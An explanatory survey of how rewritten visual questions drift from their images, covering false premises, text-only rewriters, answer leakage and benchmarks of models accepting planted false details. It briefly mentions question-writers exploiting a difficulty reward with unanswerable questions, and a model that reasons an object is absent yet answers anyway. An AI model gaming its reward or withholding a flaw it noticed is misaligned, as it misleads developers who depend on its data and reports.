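# Rewritten visual questions that their images do not support

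## What does it mean for a rewritten question to drift from its image?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a street with two buses and asked how many buses it shows, the model should answer "Two". Developers train and test these models on visual question-answer pairs, which combine a question about a particular image with a stored answer. People wrote the early pairs by hand. Much of the newer material comes from question rewriting, in which a developer has a model rephrase an existing question, complicate it or change its format, with or without writing a new answer. The rewritten question can drift from its image, meaning that the image no longer supports it. For example, the new wording may mention a dog where there is none, or ask for something no photograph could show, while the dataset still stores a confident answer.

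### Why developers rewrite old pairs

The 2015 visual question answering (VQA) dataset set the pattern for the field. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of model evaluation, it contained more than 760,000 human-written questions about more than 200,000 images, with ten independent human answers to each question. Its successor, VQA v2, often pairs the same question with two similar images that have different answers, so a model has to use the image to answer correctly. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that the answers are typically single words or short phrases.

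One-word answers suit a test because they are easy to mark, but they are poor training examples for an assistant that should explain itself. For *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted conversations, long descriptions and worked reasoning about images. They found little such material, partly, they thought, because producing it is slow and ill-defined work for crowd workers. So they gave a text-only GPT-4 each image's captions and a list of its objects with their coordinates, and it generated 158,000 samples without access to the images. Visual instruction data like this combines images with questions or requests and model-written answers. Developers use it to fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose.

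Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MAmmoTH-VL*, went back to the old academic pairs instead. They objected that these pairs cover simple tasks and give phrase-length answers with no reasoning, while step-by-step answers from human annotators cost too much at scale. After looking at 1,000 samples from each of 153 public datasets, they kept 58 datasets unchanged and discarded 35. The other 60 had brief answers that seemed worth enriching. For these, one model served as both the rewriter, which produces the new question, and the answering model, which writes the answer. The collection has 12 million entries. In one trial, training on rewritten data gave an average score of 49.9 across fifteen benchmarks, against 48.3 for the original data.

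Researchers also rewrite questions for more mundane reasons. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), in *FineVision*, merged more than 200 sources into 24 million samples and varied the phrasing of the questions so that they would not all follow one template. Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*, wanted data in five European languages without the restrictive terms attached to proprietary models' output, so they translated the human-written questions in one of their source datasets and had an openly licensed model write all the answers anew.

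### What a question takes for granted

A premise is something a question assumes to be true. In an example from *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026), asking for the colour of a bicycle assumes that there is a bicycle. If the image shows no bicycle, the question has a false premise. Asking whether there is a bicycle does not assume that there is one. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) treats these two kinds of question as different demands on a model, because judging whether an object exists is different from noticing that a question wrongly assumes it does.

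Researchers took up the problem because early models answered every question they were given. Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016), in *Question Relevance in VQA*, describe a system that answered "fire hydrant" when asked for the capital of Argentina. They distinguished questions that need no image, visual questions whose premise is false for the image, and visual questions whose premise is true. To collect examples, they paired images with random questions and asked crowd workers whether each question applied to its image. The question did not apply in 79 per cent of the 10,793 pairs.

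In *The Promise of Premise*, Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues (2017) define a question as relevant to an image if all its premises are true of that image. Premises are facts about an image that a question implies, written as tuples. For example, "What brand of racket is the man holding?" yields ⟨man⟩, ⟨racket⟩ and ⟨man, holding, racket⟩. First-order premises state that an object is present, second-order premises give an object an attribute, as in ⟨car, red⟩, and third-order premises relate two objects. To extract premises automatically, they adapted SPICE, a tool for scoring image captions that parses a sentence into a graph of objects, attributes and relations, then converts the graph into tuples.

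The extraction can produce claims that a question does not imply. "Is the little girl moving?" implies that there is a little girl, but a parser may also extract ⟨girl, moving⟩, which is what the question asks. "How many giraffes are in the image?" does not imply that there are any. Mahendru and colleagues therefore dropped existence and counting questions when they built their dataset.

That dataset pairs each VQA question with a second image in which exactly one premise is false, choosing the candidate that looks most like the original. "Is the big red dog old?" could go with a big white dog or a small red one, but not with a small white one. One question about the colour of a fork was matched with a picture of a similar meal and a pair of chopsticks. Existing labels determined which premises were false, so the method covered only 80 kinds of object, plus attributes with a clear opposite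 or rival, such as red and green. Of the 53,911 cases, 50,035 involve a missing object and 3,876 a wrong attribute. None involve relations, because the labels were too sparse. In a hand check of 1,000 cases, the premise was false for the second image 97.3 per cent of the time.

Their best detector distinguished relevant from irrelevant questions with 75.31 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy on wrong attributes was only 55.95 per cent. The models were small by today's standards and there were few attribute cases, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. The gap between the two kinds of premise still matters, because a rewriter that embellishes a question is likely to add attributes of this kind.

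Mahendru and colleagues paired existing questions with different images. When a rewriter keeps the image and changes the question, the resulting mismatch is of the same kind. Ray and colleagues point out that the crowd workers behind VQA were told to ask about an image on their screen, so the premises of their questions were true almost by construction. Mahendru and colleagues rely on this when they turn premises into extra training questions. If a sighted person has asked what the man is holding, then "Is there a man?" can safely get the answer "Yes". Rewriting removes that guarantee, so the same inference isn't safe for a question that a model wrote.

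### Supported pairs and drift

Call the image *I*, the original question *Q* and its answer *A*. A rewriter turns *Q* into *Q′*, and the dataset stores *Q′* with an answer *A′*, which may simply be the old *A*. The new pair is supported if it meets two conditions:

1. every premise of *Q′* is true of *I*;
2. *A′* answers *Q′* given *I*, so that a person looking at the image could establish it.

Drift occurs when rewriting turns a supported pair into an unsupported one. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2026) use similar notation in *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles*, but their rule is stricter. Their rewrites add a detail to the question, and the correct answer must not change. The two conditions above also allow a rewrite to ask something new, as long as the new answer is right.

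In an invented example, a photograph shows a kitchen worktop with nothing on it but a red kettle with a black lid and, to the kettle's left, a toaster. The original question is "What colour is the kettle?" and its answer is "Red".

| Rewritten question | Stored answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can you tell me the kettle's colour? | Red | Supported: harmless paraphrase |
| What colour is the kettle beside the mug? | Red | Drift: false premise, as there is no mug |
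| What colour is the kettle's lid? | Red | Drift: answer mismatch, as the lid is black |
| How much did the kettle cost? | £40 | Drift: the answer needs facts outside the image |
| What stands to the left of the kettle? | A toaster | Supported: new question, correct new answer |

The mug is the awkward case because "Red" is still true of the kettle, so anyone who checks only whether the answer is right will pass the pair. People often forgive this sort of slip. Shah and colleagues had models add details to questions without seeing the image, so that the details were made up, then gave the questions to paid crowd workers and four vision-language models. Where most people answered yes to a yes-or-no question, the models said yes only 45 to 63 per cent of the time. The researchers think people let a partly false question through when the false part does not matter much. That tolerance makes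 sense in conversation, where the listener can see what the speaker must have meant, but it is a poor standard for stored data, because the pair records "Red" as the proper response to a question about a mug that is not in the picture.

In the lid example, the image supports the question's premise, but the answer fits the original question and not the rewritten one. This can happen in any pipeline that rewords a question and keeps its answer. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026), for example, a program writes the question and computes the answer, and a model then puts the question into natural wording. An answer written for the new question can also be wrong. One rewrite printed by Guo and colleagues asks for the average favourability ratings of the United States and Germany on a chart. The model misread a 57 as 54 and a 59 as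 65, so it gave Germany the higher average, although the chart puts the United States ahead by half a point.

Drift is harder to define when a question calls for facts outside the image, because every answer uses some background knowledge, if only of what a kettle is. *From Pixels to Prompts* describes a dataset, OK-VQA, whose questions deliberately call for knowledge of tools, history or science. But a question about the price of this kettle does drift, because the price is a particular fact about the scene that neither the photograph nor general knowledge supplies. Guo and colleagues show a real example, in which the rewriter turned a caption about a smartphone armband into a request to predict the product's sales for the next quarter. The stored answer forecasts sales of 10,000, 11,000 and 12,100 units over three months and revenue of about $348,000, although at the stated price of $29.99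 those units would bring in nearly $1 million.

The second condition is also harder to meet with long answers, because they make many claims. In a geometry problem from the same collection, the rewriter left the question unchanged and filled in the working for a stored answer of 42 degrees. The working treats two equal angles as if they added up to 180 degrees, arrives at 180 − 68 − 110, and gives the result as 42 when it is 2. The final answer is correct, but the explanation that a model would learn from is wrong. Because the question has no false premise, a check for false premises would miss this error, and so would a check of the answer's last line alone.

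Some questions also have false premises by design. *MMOOC* (2026), a benchmark of questions that models should decline, uses a prompt to generate such questions and stores "I can't answer" as the answer. These pairs are harmless because the answer does not assume that the premise is true. *MMOOC* divides them into false entity premises ("What is the dog holding?" when the image has no dog) and false attribute premises, where the thing exists but lacks an attribute that the question assumes. Its example of a false attribute premise is a question about the colour of a man's hat when he is not wearing one. Mahendru and colleagues would classify the missing hat as an absent object, so counts of "object" and "attribute" errors from different studies may not match.

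### Stored faults and hallucinations

Drift is a fault in a dataset, whether or not anyone trains on it, while hallucination occurs in a model's response. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as content that is unsupported by the input image or contradicts it. Under its rules, a factual claim that nobody can verify from the image counts as a hallucination, but an expression of uncertainty such as "it looks like" does not. In one example, the model MiniCPM was asked in French what the black sheep was doing, and it replied that the sheep was grazing, with its head bent down to the grass. All three annotators marked the words "black sheep" themselves as a hallucination.

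If a user had asked that question, the mistake would have ended with the conversation. But when a model is writing a dataset, the same sentence is stored as the answer. Fine-tuning with the method of Liu and colleagues then trains a model to predict that answer, whether or not it is true. A rewriter can also pass on its mistakes through the question it writes. If it hallucinates a mug, the answering model has to respond to a question that assumes the mug is there.

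Baiamonte and colleagues found cases of the first route when they read examples that human reviewers had marked as bad. They traced many of the errors to the source material, such as faulty transcripts of spoken image descriptions. These errors are not drift, because the original was already unsupported. Most of the other errors matched known weaknesses of vision-language models, and counting was the worst. About 40 per cent of the answers their model wrote to counting questions had the wrong number. This figure measures wrong answers, not changed premises, because people had written the questions and the model had only translated them. Annotators with access to the images corrected the counts by hand before the dataset came out.

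## Why do language models change the premise when they rewrite a question?

Rewriting usually makes a question longer or more specific, which requires extra detail. A model with no good source for that detail tends to add whatever would be plausible in such a scene, and many developers have built pipelines that give it little else to draw on.

### The rewriter never sees the image

The data of Liu and colleagues are the best-documented case. For each photograph, their text-only models had five captions, from a public collection called COCO, and a list of boxes. Each box names an object and gives the edges of a rectangle around it as fractions of the picture's width and height. From these the models wrote 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that involve reasoning. They wrote new questions rather than rewriting old ones, but a rewriter that gets only text also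 cannot see the picture.

The prompt told the model that it was "seeing a single image" and should answer accordingly. It also limited the model to questions with definite answers, about things it could confidently say were or were not in the picture. The rule was sensible, but the model had only text to apply it to. The researchers' sample conversations, included in the prompt for the model to imitate, also encouraged it to write as if it could see the image. In one of them, written from five captions about a skier, a reply begins "Based on what I can see in the photo".

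One example, printed in full, shows how guesses get into a model's description of an image. The captions describe people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park. The boxes cover three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars. The model's description puts one backpack near the left rear wheel, although neither the captions nor the boxes mention a wheel. It puts the bicycle on the left side of the SUV, but the bicycle's box lies entirely inside the SUV's, and two-dimensional coordinates cannot show whether the bicycle is in front of the SUV or behind it. It places the second suitcase near the centre of the parking area, although its box is close to the left edge of the image. One backpack and one suitcase have almost identical boxes, so they may be a single bag labelled twice, in which case the description includes a bag that isn't there.

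Some of these guesses may be right. But a follow-up question about "the backpack by the left rear wheel" would turn a guess into a premise, and the finished pair would not show that this detail was guessed rather than taken from the captions.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *To See is to Believe*, show several wrong answers from this dataset, including errors about colour and location. They blame the coarse captions and boxes. To address this, they had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write 220,000 new samples from 110,000 photographs. The new text used more words for position, number, size, colour, material and shape. That comparison measures the text's detail rather than its accuracy, and the paper gives examples of errors in the old data but no error rate.

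*SVIT* (2023) still had GPT-4 work from text, but added descriptions of individual regions to the captions and boxes, and produced 4.2 million samples. Richer text leaves fewer gaps to fill, but it doesn't establish which objects are absent. Caption writers mention what seems worth mentioning, and box labels cover a fixed list of objects, so an image may contain a mug that neither records. When the text doesn't mention a mug, a text-only rewriter can't check whether "the kettle beside the mug" fits the image.

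### The text is already wrong

A caption can also contain things that are not in the picture, especially if a model wrote it. In *See Different, Think Better*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model describe each image, then gave the description and a list of detected objects to a text-only model, DeepSeek-chat V2, which wrote seven questions per image. One description wrongly included trees in a field of zebras, and the text-only model wrote the question "Are there trees in the field?"

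Dai and colleagues say that a language model naturally tends to ask about such invented details. Their example is evidence that errors pass from caption to question, but they do not count how often this happens.

This was intentional in their pipeline. The prompt asked for questions that would help to verify the description, and "Are there trees in the field?" does not assume that there are any. A different model, which could see the image, then wrote the answer. Three more models voted on each question-answer pair, which removed about 20 per cent of the answers. That figure does not measure how many questions had false premises.

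A pipeline built only to produce varied or difficult questions has no such purpose. Given the same faulty description, a model could just as easily write "How many trees are behind the zebras?", which presupposes that there are trees. The sample output in Dai and colleagues' prompt includes a question of this form, "How many zebras are in the herd?", which is safe only because the image does contain zebras.

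Asking a language model for more detail can easily change the facts. In another step of the project, Dai and colleagues created altered scenes by asking DeepSeek-chat to replace one word of a caption with more detailed alternatives. In their example, "grass" became "green meadow", "golden wheat", "brown tundra" and "sandy desert". This did no harm because an image generator then drew a new picture to match each caption. But a rewritten question is still paired with the original picture, so the same kind of substitution can make it refer to something the picture doesn't show.

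### The prompt asks for a harder question

Much of the pressure to add detail comes from Evol-Instruct, a method that *WizardLM* (2023) introduced for text instructions. *WizardLM* started with 52,000 fairly simple instructions. ChatGPT rewrote each one and answered the result, and four rounds of this produced 250,000 instructions. In each round, ChatGPT received one of six prompts, chosen at random. Five make an instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the enquiry, replacing general ideas with more concrete ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or complicating the input, for example with a table or code. The sixth produces a completely new instruction in the same field.

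The prompt for adding a constraint requires a version that is "a bit harder to handle" for systems such as ChatGPT. The rewriter must add one constraint or requirement in no more than 10 to 20 words, and people must still be able to understand and respond to the result.

Adding a constraint to a text-only instruction rarely makes it false, because the instruction itself defines the task. If someone asks for a poem about a dog and the rewriter adds that the dog is old and lives on a boat, the poem is about an old dog on a boat. When a question is about a photograph, the facts are already fixed. Some constraints are still harmless, such as "answer in one word", which limits the reply and makes no claim about the picture. But a constraint that narrows down which thing the question is about usually does so by describing the scene, and so adds premises.

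A rewriter can add many claims to a question in a few words. If it turns "the kettle" into "the tall steel kettle beside the striped mug on the wooden worktop", the ten added words introduce two objects, four attributes and two spatial relations, all of which must be true of the image.

Nothing in the original method would check them. *WizardLM* lists four signs that a rewrite has failed:

- ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the original;
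- the answer is under 80 words and contains "sorry";
- the answer consists only of punctuation and very common words;
- the rewrite copies phrases from the prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

Applied to images, the "sorry" rule would catch the failure if the answering model gave a short apology for not finding a mug. But *WizardLM* puts failed instructions back into the pool for another attempt in the next round. An image version would therefore discard the apology and try again, and a question with a false premise would get through as soon as the model answered it without apologising.

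Errors can also build up when a question is rewritten repeatedly. If each rewrite had a 5 per cent chance of adding a false detail, and later rewrites never removed one, about 19 per cent of questions would contain at least one after four rounds (1 − 0.95⁴). The 5 per cent is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any pipeline that feeds its output back in.

*MMEvol* (2024), which adapted Evol-Instruct to images, instructs the rewriter to include one or two new kinds of visual object and to stay consistent with the image. A rewriter can do both only if the picture contains suitable objects that the question has not yet used. On the worktop with the red kettle, the only such object is the toaster. Requiring more reasoning can also lead to a question that the image does not support, even if no objects are added. Guo and colleagues' rewriter produced a question that called for a sales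 forecast for a smartphone armband. This is harder than a question about what the armband looks like, but the picture does not contain the answer.

### The format changes

Developers often turn multiple-choice questions into open ones because a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing. *SynthRL* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) did so for this reason before rewriting a set of mathematics questions, and also removed the yes-or-no questions. But the options show what kind of answer to give and include the premise that one of them is right. Without them, the question may no longer have a single answer.

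*MTA-Agent* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) includes a check for this. Its pipeline turns questions from five visual datasets into training material for agents that search the web, so the starting questions need one definite answer. A small model first discards any question that does not need an image. GPT-5 then rewrites the rest as open questions, removing the options and reducing each stored answer to a name. It must also reject any question that makes no sense without its options, such as "This person is playing a similar sport to whom?" A viewer who recognises the sport can choose the right athlete from a short list, but without the list almost anyone who plays a similar sport would fit, and the stored answer is an arbitrary pick from thousands.

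The image can no longer establish the stored answer to the question about the athlete. The question has no false premise, since the picture shows a person playing a sport.

Researchers working on text questions have written more detailed rules for the same problem. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) converts a multiple-choice question to a fill-in-the-blank one only if the answer is a unique entity or statement that makes sense without the options, and the sentence has one natural place for the blank. This excludes questions that ask which of the following is incorrect or most suitable, and those with "all of the above" as an option. The rules would suit visual questions too. For example, removing the options from "Which of these is not in the picture?" would turn a question with one right answer into one with countless right answers.

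Reformatting can add claims as well as lose them. Peng and colleagues tell GPT-5 to mention "in the image" in each question, which implies that the picture shows the thing being asked about. They also have it add a few words to identify the answer, such as "Birmingham, city in Alabama", which would be wrong if the photograph showed the English city. In the last of their five stages, which is partly meant to catch rewriting errors, they give GPT-5 the image and a web search tool and ask it whether the answer is correct. They drop the pair unless the reply is a clear yes.

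People later checked 444 of the finished question chains and judged 89.4 per cent of the individual answers correct. The chains also include questions that the agent wrote from web pages, so this figure reflects wrong answers across the whole pipeline and does not isolate those caused by rewriting.

The opposite conversion, from an open question to multiple choice, adds the premise that one option is right and seems to make models less likely to object. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested several models on unanswerable visual questions with and without options. In one category, GPT-4o declined to answer 57.1 per cent of the time with options and 89.2 per cent without them.

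### The rewriter adds detail to help

Some rewriters add detail to make a question easier. *Rephrase, Augment, Reason* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2023) notes that people's questions are often vague. "What color wetsuit is he wearing?" is hard to answer if it is unclear who "he" is. The paper's method, RepARe, rewrites the question when a model has to answer it, and does not produce a dataset.

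In RepARe, the vision-language model first writes a caption and a rationale, which is an explanation of how to reach an answer, and then describes the objects that the question and the rationale mention. The model's language component uses these notes to write four new versions of the question, this time without the image. The full model then answers the original and the new versions, and RepARe keeps the question whose answer has the highest probability, P(*a* | *I*, *q*), where *I* is the image, *q* the question and *a* the model's answer. The question about the wetsuit becomes one about "the person riding the wave on the surfboard". With the model BLIP-2, accuracy on VQA v2 rose from 62.58 to 66.43 per cent.

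Each rewrite adds premises, and RepARe does little to test them. A separate language model discards rewrites that contradict the original question, but changing "the kettle" to "the kettle beside the mug" would pass this check even if the image shows no mug. Prasad and colleagues also say they did not examine whether the rationales were true.

A different fault, which has been measured, is that a rewrite can add the correct answer to the question. RepARe changed "The men facing the camera are all wearing what?" to "The men facing the camera are all wearing the same pair of sunglasses?", and the correct answer was "sunglasses". In a random sample of 100 questions from the A-OKVQA dataset, 7 per cent of the rewrites contained a correct answer that was not in the original question. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14 per cent.

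This is an example of answer leakage rather than drift. The added detail is true, since the men are wearing sunglasses, but it gives away the answer, so the image is no longer needed. A false detail would instead make the question conflict with the image. Both faults occur when a model copies material from generated notes into a question without checking how it changes the question. The 7 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often such rewriting adds a false premise.

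Prasad and colleagues argue that leakage gives RepARe no unfair advantage, since the same model extracted the detail from the same image without access to the correct answer. That is reasonable for a method that only has to answer the current question. Leakage would do more damage in a stored dataset, because the question would contain its own answer every time someone used it. In a blind test, where the model gets the question without the image, BLIP-2's language component correctly answered 32.84 per cent of the original VQA v2 questions and 40.53 per cent of the rewritten ones. With the image, accuracy on the rewritten questions was 67.28 per cent, so most of them had not become trivial.

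### What changes when the rewriter can see the image

Giving the rewriter the image without a caption removes two of these causes, because it no longer has to fill in what a caption left out and cannot copy a caption's errors. It can still misread the image. The gains that Wang and colleagues report from GPT-4V's data are hard to attribute to fewer errors. When they trained a 13-billion-parameter model on that data in place of Liu and colleagues' data, its score on a test of open-ended questions rose from 70.7 to 76.7, but its score on POPE, which tests whether models can identify which objects are present, slipped from 85.9 to 85.3.

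Access to the image can even make rewriting worse. When Prasad and colleagues included it in the step that merges notes into the question, BLIP-2's accuracy on a development set fell from 67.28 to 63.18 per cent. The model rewrote "What is behind the boy?" as a long statement about a person doing a skateboard trick behind him, whereas in the version written without the image, the boy was doing the trick. Prasad and colleagues concluded that the image distracted the model from what was mainly a language task. BLIP-2's language component had only 3 billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence about the rewriters that developers use now.

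Letting the rewriter see the image does not fix the format problem, because the options are still missing. It does not prevent leakage either, since a rewriter that can see the answer can also write it into the question.

The pressure to make questions harder also contributes to changed premises, and there is more evidence for this cause. Wu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash both the image and the question and asked for a much more challenging version with the same answer. They withheld the answer to prevent superficial paraphrases, so the model had to work out the answer it was supposed to preserve. They accept that not every attempt succeeds, and they keep a rewrite only if another model still reaches the original answer in at least 4 of 16 tries, and in at least two fewer than it did for the original question. About 8,000 original questions yielded 3,380 harder versions that passed.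 The check tests only the answers, so a question about the red kettle beside a non-existent mug could pass it.

Other developers who show the model the image have also added safeguards. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) asks for deeper reasoning instead of longer questions or extra parts, which removes one reason to add descriptive clauses. Its prompt requires questions to be consistent with the image, and a judge model still filters the results. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEvol*, use different rewriting instructions for charts, geometry and other types of image, and each instruction specifies which visual evidence the new question must depend on. A separate gate then tests whether the question rests on visible evidence, agrees with the image and cannot be answered from the text alone. They keep the gate independent because a model that scores its own questions will favour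 its own style. These developers evidently did not think that showing the model the image was enough, although their safeguards do not show how often image-based rewriting goes wrong.

The pressure is greatest when training rewards a model for asking difficult questions. *RISE* (2026) warns that a question writer may then exploit the reward with questions that are only weakly connected to the image or that nobody could answer from it. Impossible questions can earn the reward because they are reliably difficult. In *VisPlay* (2025), where the question writer sees the image and learns to ask harder questions over successive rounds, the estimated accuracy of the stored answers fell from 72 to 61 per cent. Some of the wrong answers may have come from questions with false premises, but others may have come from questions that were too hard for the model answering them.

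## Why does the model that writes the answer not object?

A question with a false premise spoils a dataset only if the answering model accepts the premise. If a question asks for the colour of the kettle beside the mug, and the image has no mug, the model could reply that the kettle is red but no mug is visible. A developer could keep that reply or drop the question because of it. If the model replies only "Red", the mistake goes into the dataset.

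Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure whether vision-language models accept false premises that researchers planted in questions about images. They do not measure how often rewriting produces such premises, and none of them examines an answering model inside a data pipeline, so their relevance to such pipelines is indirect. A recurring result is that a model can correctly say that an object is absent, then answer a question that assumes it is there.

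### Asking about an object and assuming it

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate errors in seeing the image from errors caused by the wording of the prompt. Their benchmark, HalluScope, has two sets of about 3,000 photographs. For each photograph, they chose an object that was present, a random absent object, and an absent object that would suit the scene. They chose the last by calculating which objects tend to appear together and taking the absent object with the strongest links to everything in the picture. One baseball scene had a bat, a belt and sunglasses but no baseball cap, so they chose the cap.

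They then asked each model whether each of the three objects was there. A fourth question presupposed that the suitable but absent object was present, as in "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" GPT-5 mini wrote these questions from a caption and the names of the objects, much as a text-only rewriter would. The table shows the results for the set whose candidate objects came from human labels.

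| Model | Says the object is absent when asked directly (%) | Rejects a question that assumes the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.6 | 6.3 |

Poor object recognition does not explain these figures. In the same set, every model recognised at least 92 per cent of the objects that were present and correctly said that at least 85 per cent of randomly chosen absent objects were not there. Scores fell when the absent object was one that would fit the scene, and fell further when the question assumed the object was present.

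The right-hand column may even make the models look better than they are. A judge model decided whether each reply indicated that the object was present, and it was told to answer no if the reply did not mention the object. Under that rule, a reply of just "Nike" to the question about the cap could count as a rejection.

### When a real object stands in for the absent one

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, tested a harder case, in which the picture contains something that looks like the absent object. They had Qwen3.5-Plus find a visible object and an absent lookalike in each of 258 photographs. In one, a person on a bench is holding a newspaper, and the lookalike is a magazine. Each photograph then had four questions. Averaged over ten models, five of which also ran in a reasoning mode, the scores were:

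- 97.4 per cent when asked whether the real object was there;
- 77.8 per cent when asked whether the lookalike was there;
- 72.8 per cent when a question assumed an unrelated absent object;
- 43.5 per cent when a question assumed the lookalike.

For the last two, a model scored only if it rejected the premise or declined to answer because of it. Qwen3.5-Plus did best on the last question, with 74.8 per cent, and Gemma-3-4B did worst, with 1.9 per cent. Faulty labels are unlikely to explain the low scores, because a human check confirmed that the supposedly absent object was absent in 113 of 114 cases. But the wording may have made the task harder, because the questions offered a choice, such as left or right, and *VisionTrap* found that GPT-4o declined less often when given options.

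In more than two thirds of the errors in reasoning mode, the same model had correctly denied the lookalike when asked directly. Wang and colleagues used a language model to read the reasoning in these cases and sort the failures into two main kinds and a catch-all category.

In the first kind, which was more common, the model treats the real object as evidence for the absent one. When asked whether the magazine was in the upper or lower half of the picture, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the paper looked like "a newspaper or a large magazine". It then located the newspaper, called it the magazine and answered that it was in the lower half. In the second kind, the model points to nothing in the picture and assumes that the object exists because the question mentions it.

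This matters for rewriting because a rewriter that misreads an image will often mistake one thing for a similar one. If it takes the newspaper for a magazine, it will write a question about a magazine, and the answering model will find something in the picture that roughly fits.

In another example, a model answered even after reaching the right conclusion. Asked whether the licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, Qwen3.5-Plus reasoned that there was no licence plate, but added, "I have to answer the question." It considered which of two other signs the user might have meant, and replied that the plate was to the right.

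More reasoning made this problem worse. The five models tested in both modes rejected 60.9 per cent of lookalike premises when they answered without reasoning first, but only 40.2 per cent when they reasoned first. On the direct question about the same lookalikes, reasoning raised their average score slightly, from 79.3 to 81.2 per cent. Reasoning seems to help when the model has to decide whether the object is there, but to hurt when the question assumes it is. The classification into kinds is less certain than these scores, since a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer.

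*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models raise a correct objection in their reasoning but omit it from their reply. It gave 14 models 3,146 flawed inputs, including contradictions, vague wording and missing images. On average, the models pointed out the flaw 33.2 per cent of the time. The researchers also examined the reasoning of five models. In their reasoning, these models identified 47 per cent of the flaws, but in their final replies they identified 28 per cent. Of the flaws they identified in their reasoning, they left 46 per cent out of the reply. Some of those replies may have corrected for the flaw without mentioning it, which the scoring counted as a miss. Even then, a dataset that stores only final answers would lose the warning.

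### Which false details get through

Models accept some false premises more readily than others. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on conversations about 1,080 images. Each conversation had ten questions about one thing in the image. The first three described it correctly, and the other seven repeated a description with one error. Two judge models decided whether each reply corrected the error, and they agreed well with two human annotators on 360 replies.

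Qwen-VL-Max corrected the premise in 68.8 per cent of its replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 58.8 per cent, GPT-4o in 48.2 per cent, GPT-5.4 in 29.4 per cent and GPT-5 in 7.9 per cent. GPT-4o is older than GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, so developers cannot assume that a newer model will object more often. A single question in a data pipeline is more like the first false question than the seventh, and some models did better on the first. GPT-5.4 corrected 36.8 per cent of the first false questions and 26.7 per cent of the last.

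On average, the models corrected 56 per cent of errors about what the thing was, 41 per cent of errors about an attribute such as colour, and 15 per cent of errors about location. The gap between the first two depended on the words chosen, and was not reliable in a small follow-up with different substitutions. In that follow-up, the models still corrected location errors least often, but by a narrower margin.

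Some of the location errors look much like drift. In one, the researchers changed a pizza "on a black tray" to a pizza "on a black tray near an oven" and asked about the crust. Qwen3.6-Plus answered that it was golden-brown and did not mention the oven. A rewriter that has to make a question more specific would naturally add a phrase like this, and the models were least likely to correct this type of false detail.

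Ma and colleagues warn that going along with a false description is not always a mistake. If someone calls a train a bus and asks whether it is on the tracks, a helpful listener may answer without correcting the word. In a stored question-answer pair, though, calling the train a bus is still an error.

Errors are also harder for models to catch in longer questions. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models with yes-or-no questions at seven levels of detail, starting with one object and adding attributes and relations. Each question had exactly one false element, so the right answer was always "No". The accuracy of InternVL3.5-14B fell from about 80 per cent at the simplest level to about 20 per cent at the most detailed levels on one set of images, and from about 58 to 15 per cent on another.

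A model that says "Yes" more readily to long questions would produce the same pattern without misjudging any particular detail. Xiao and colleagues therefore paired each false question in their main benchmark with a true version and gave credit only if the model got both right. Each question had five options, so a model that guessed would get both right 4 per cent of the time. The hardest were "what" questions that gave an object one false attribute, as an embellished rewrite may also do. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 58.2 per cent on these questions in one set and 49.6 per cent in the other. InternVL3.5-14B scored 21.8 and 15.6 per cent.

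Models can similarly accept a wrong count in the prompt. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues asked models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three. The models often corrected the count when there were few objects, but increasingly repeated the prompt's count as the number of objects grew.

Models are fairly good at spotting questions that nobody could answer, but worse at spotting contradictions, such as a text that conflicts with its image. *MMPCBench* gives models a score out of 100 that combines how often they point out a flaw with how well they explain and handle it. The average was 65.4 for questions that went beyond the available evidence and 21.0 for contradictions. GPT-5.1 scored 87.5 and 7.2. An answering model is therefore more likely to object when a rewritten question is about the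 price of a kettle in the image than when it mentions a mug that isn't there.

### The same edit, made on purpose

To build tests like these, researchers deliberately make the edit that drift makes by accident. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, automated it in three steps:

1. A vision-language model looks for a premise *p* of a chosen type in the image, such as an object's colour or the text on a sign.
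2. The same model writes a short caption that includes *p*.
3. A text-only model replaces *p* with an incorrect premise *p′*, then writes a question that states *p′* as fact and asks about something else.

For a valid question, the third step keeps *p*. The thirteen types range from the existence of an object to spatial relations, emotions and common sense. Ma and colleagues' method is similar but more tightly controlled. They prompted a model to change only one word of a description if possible, or one short phrase if not. They then reviewed every result by hand.

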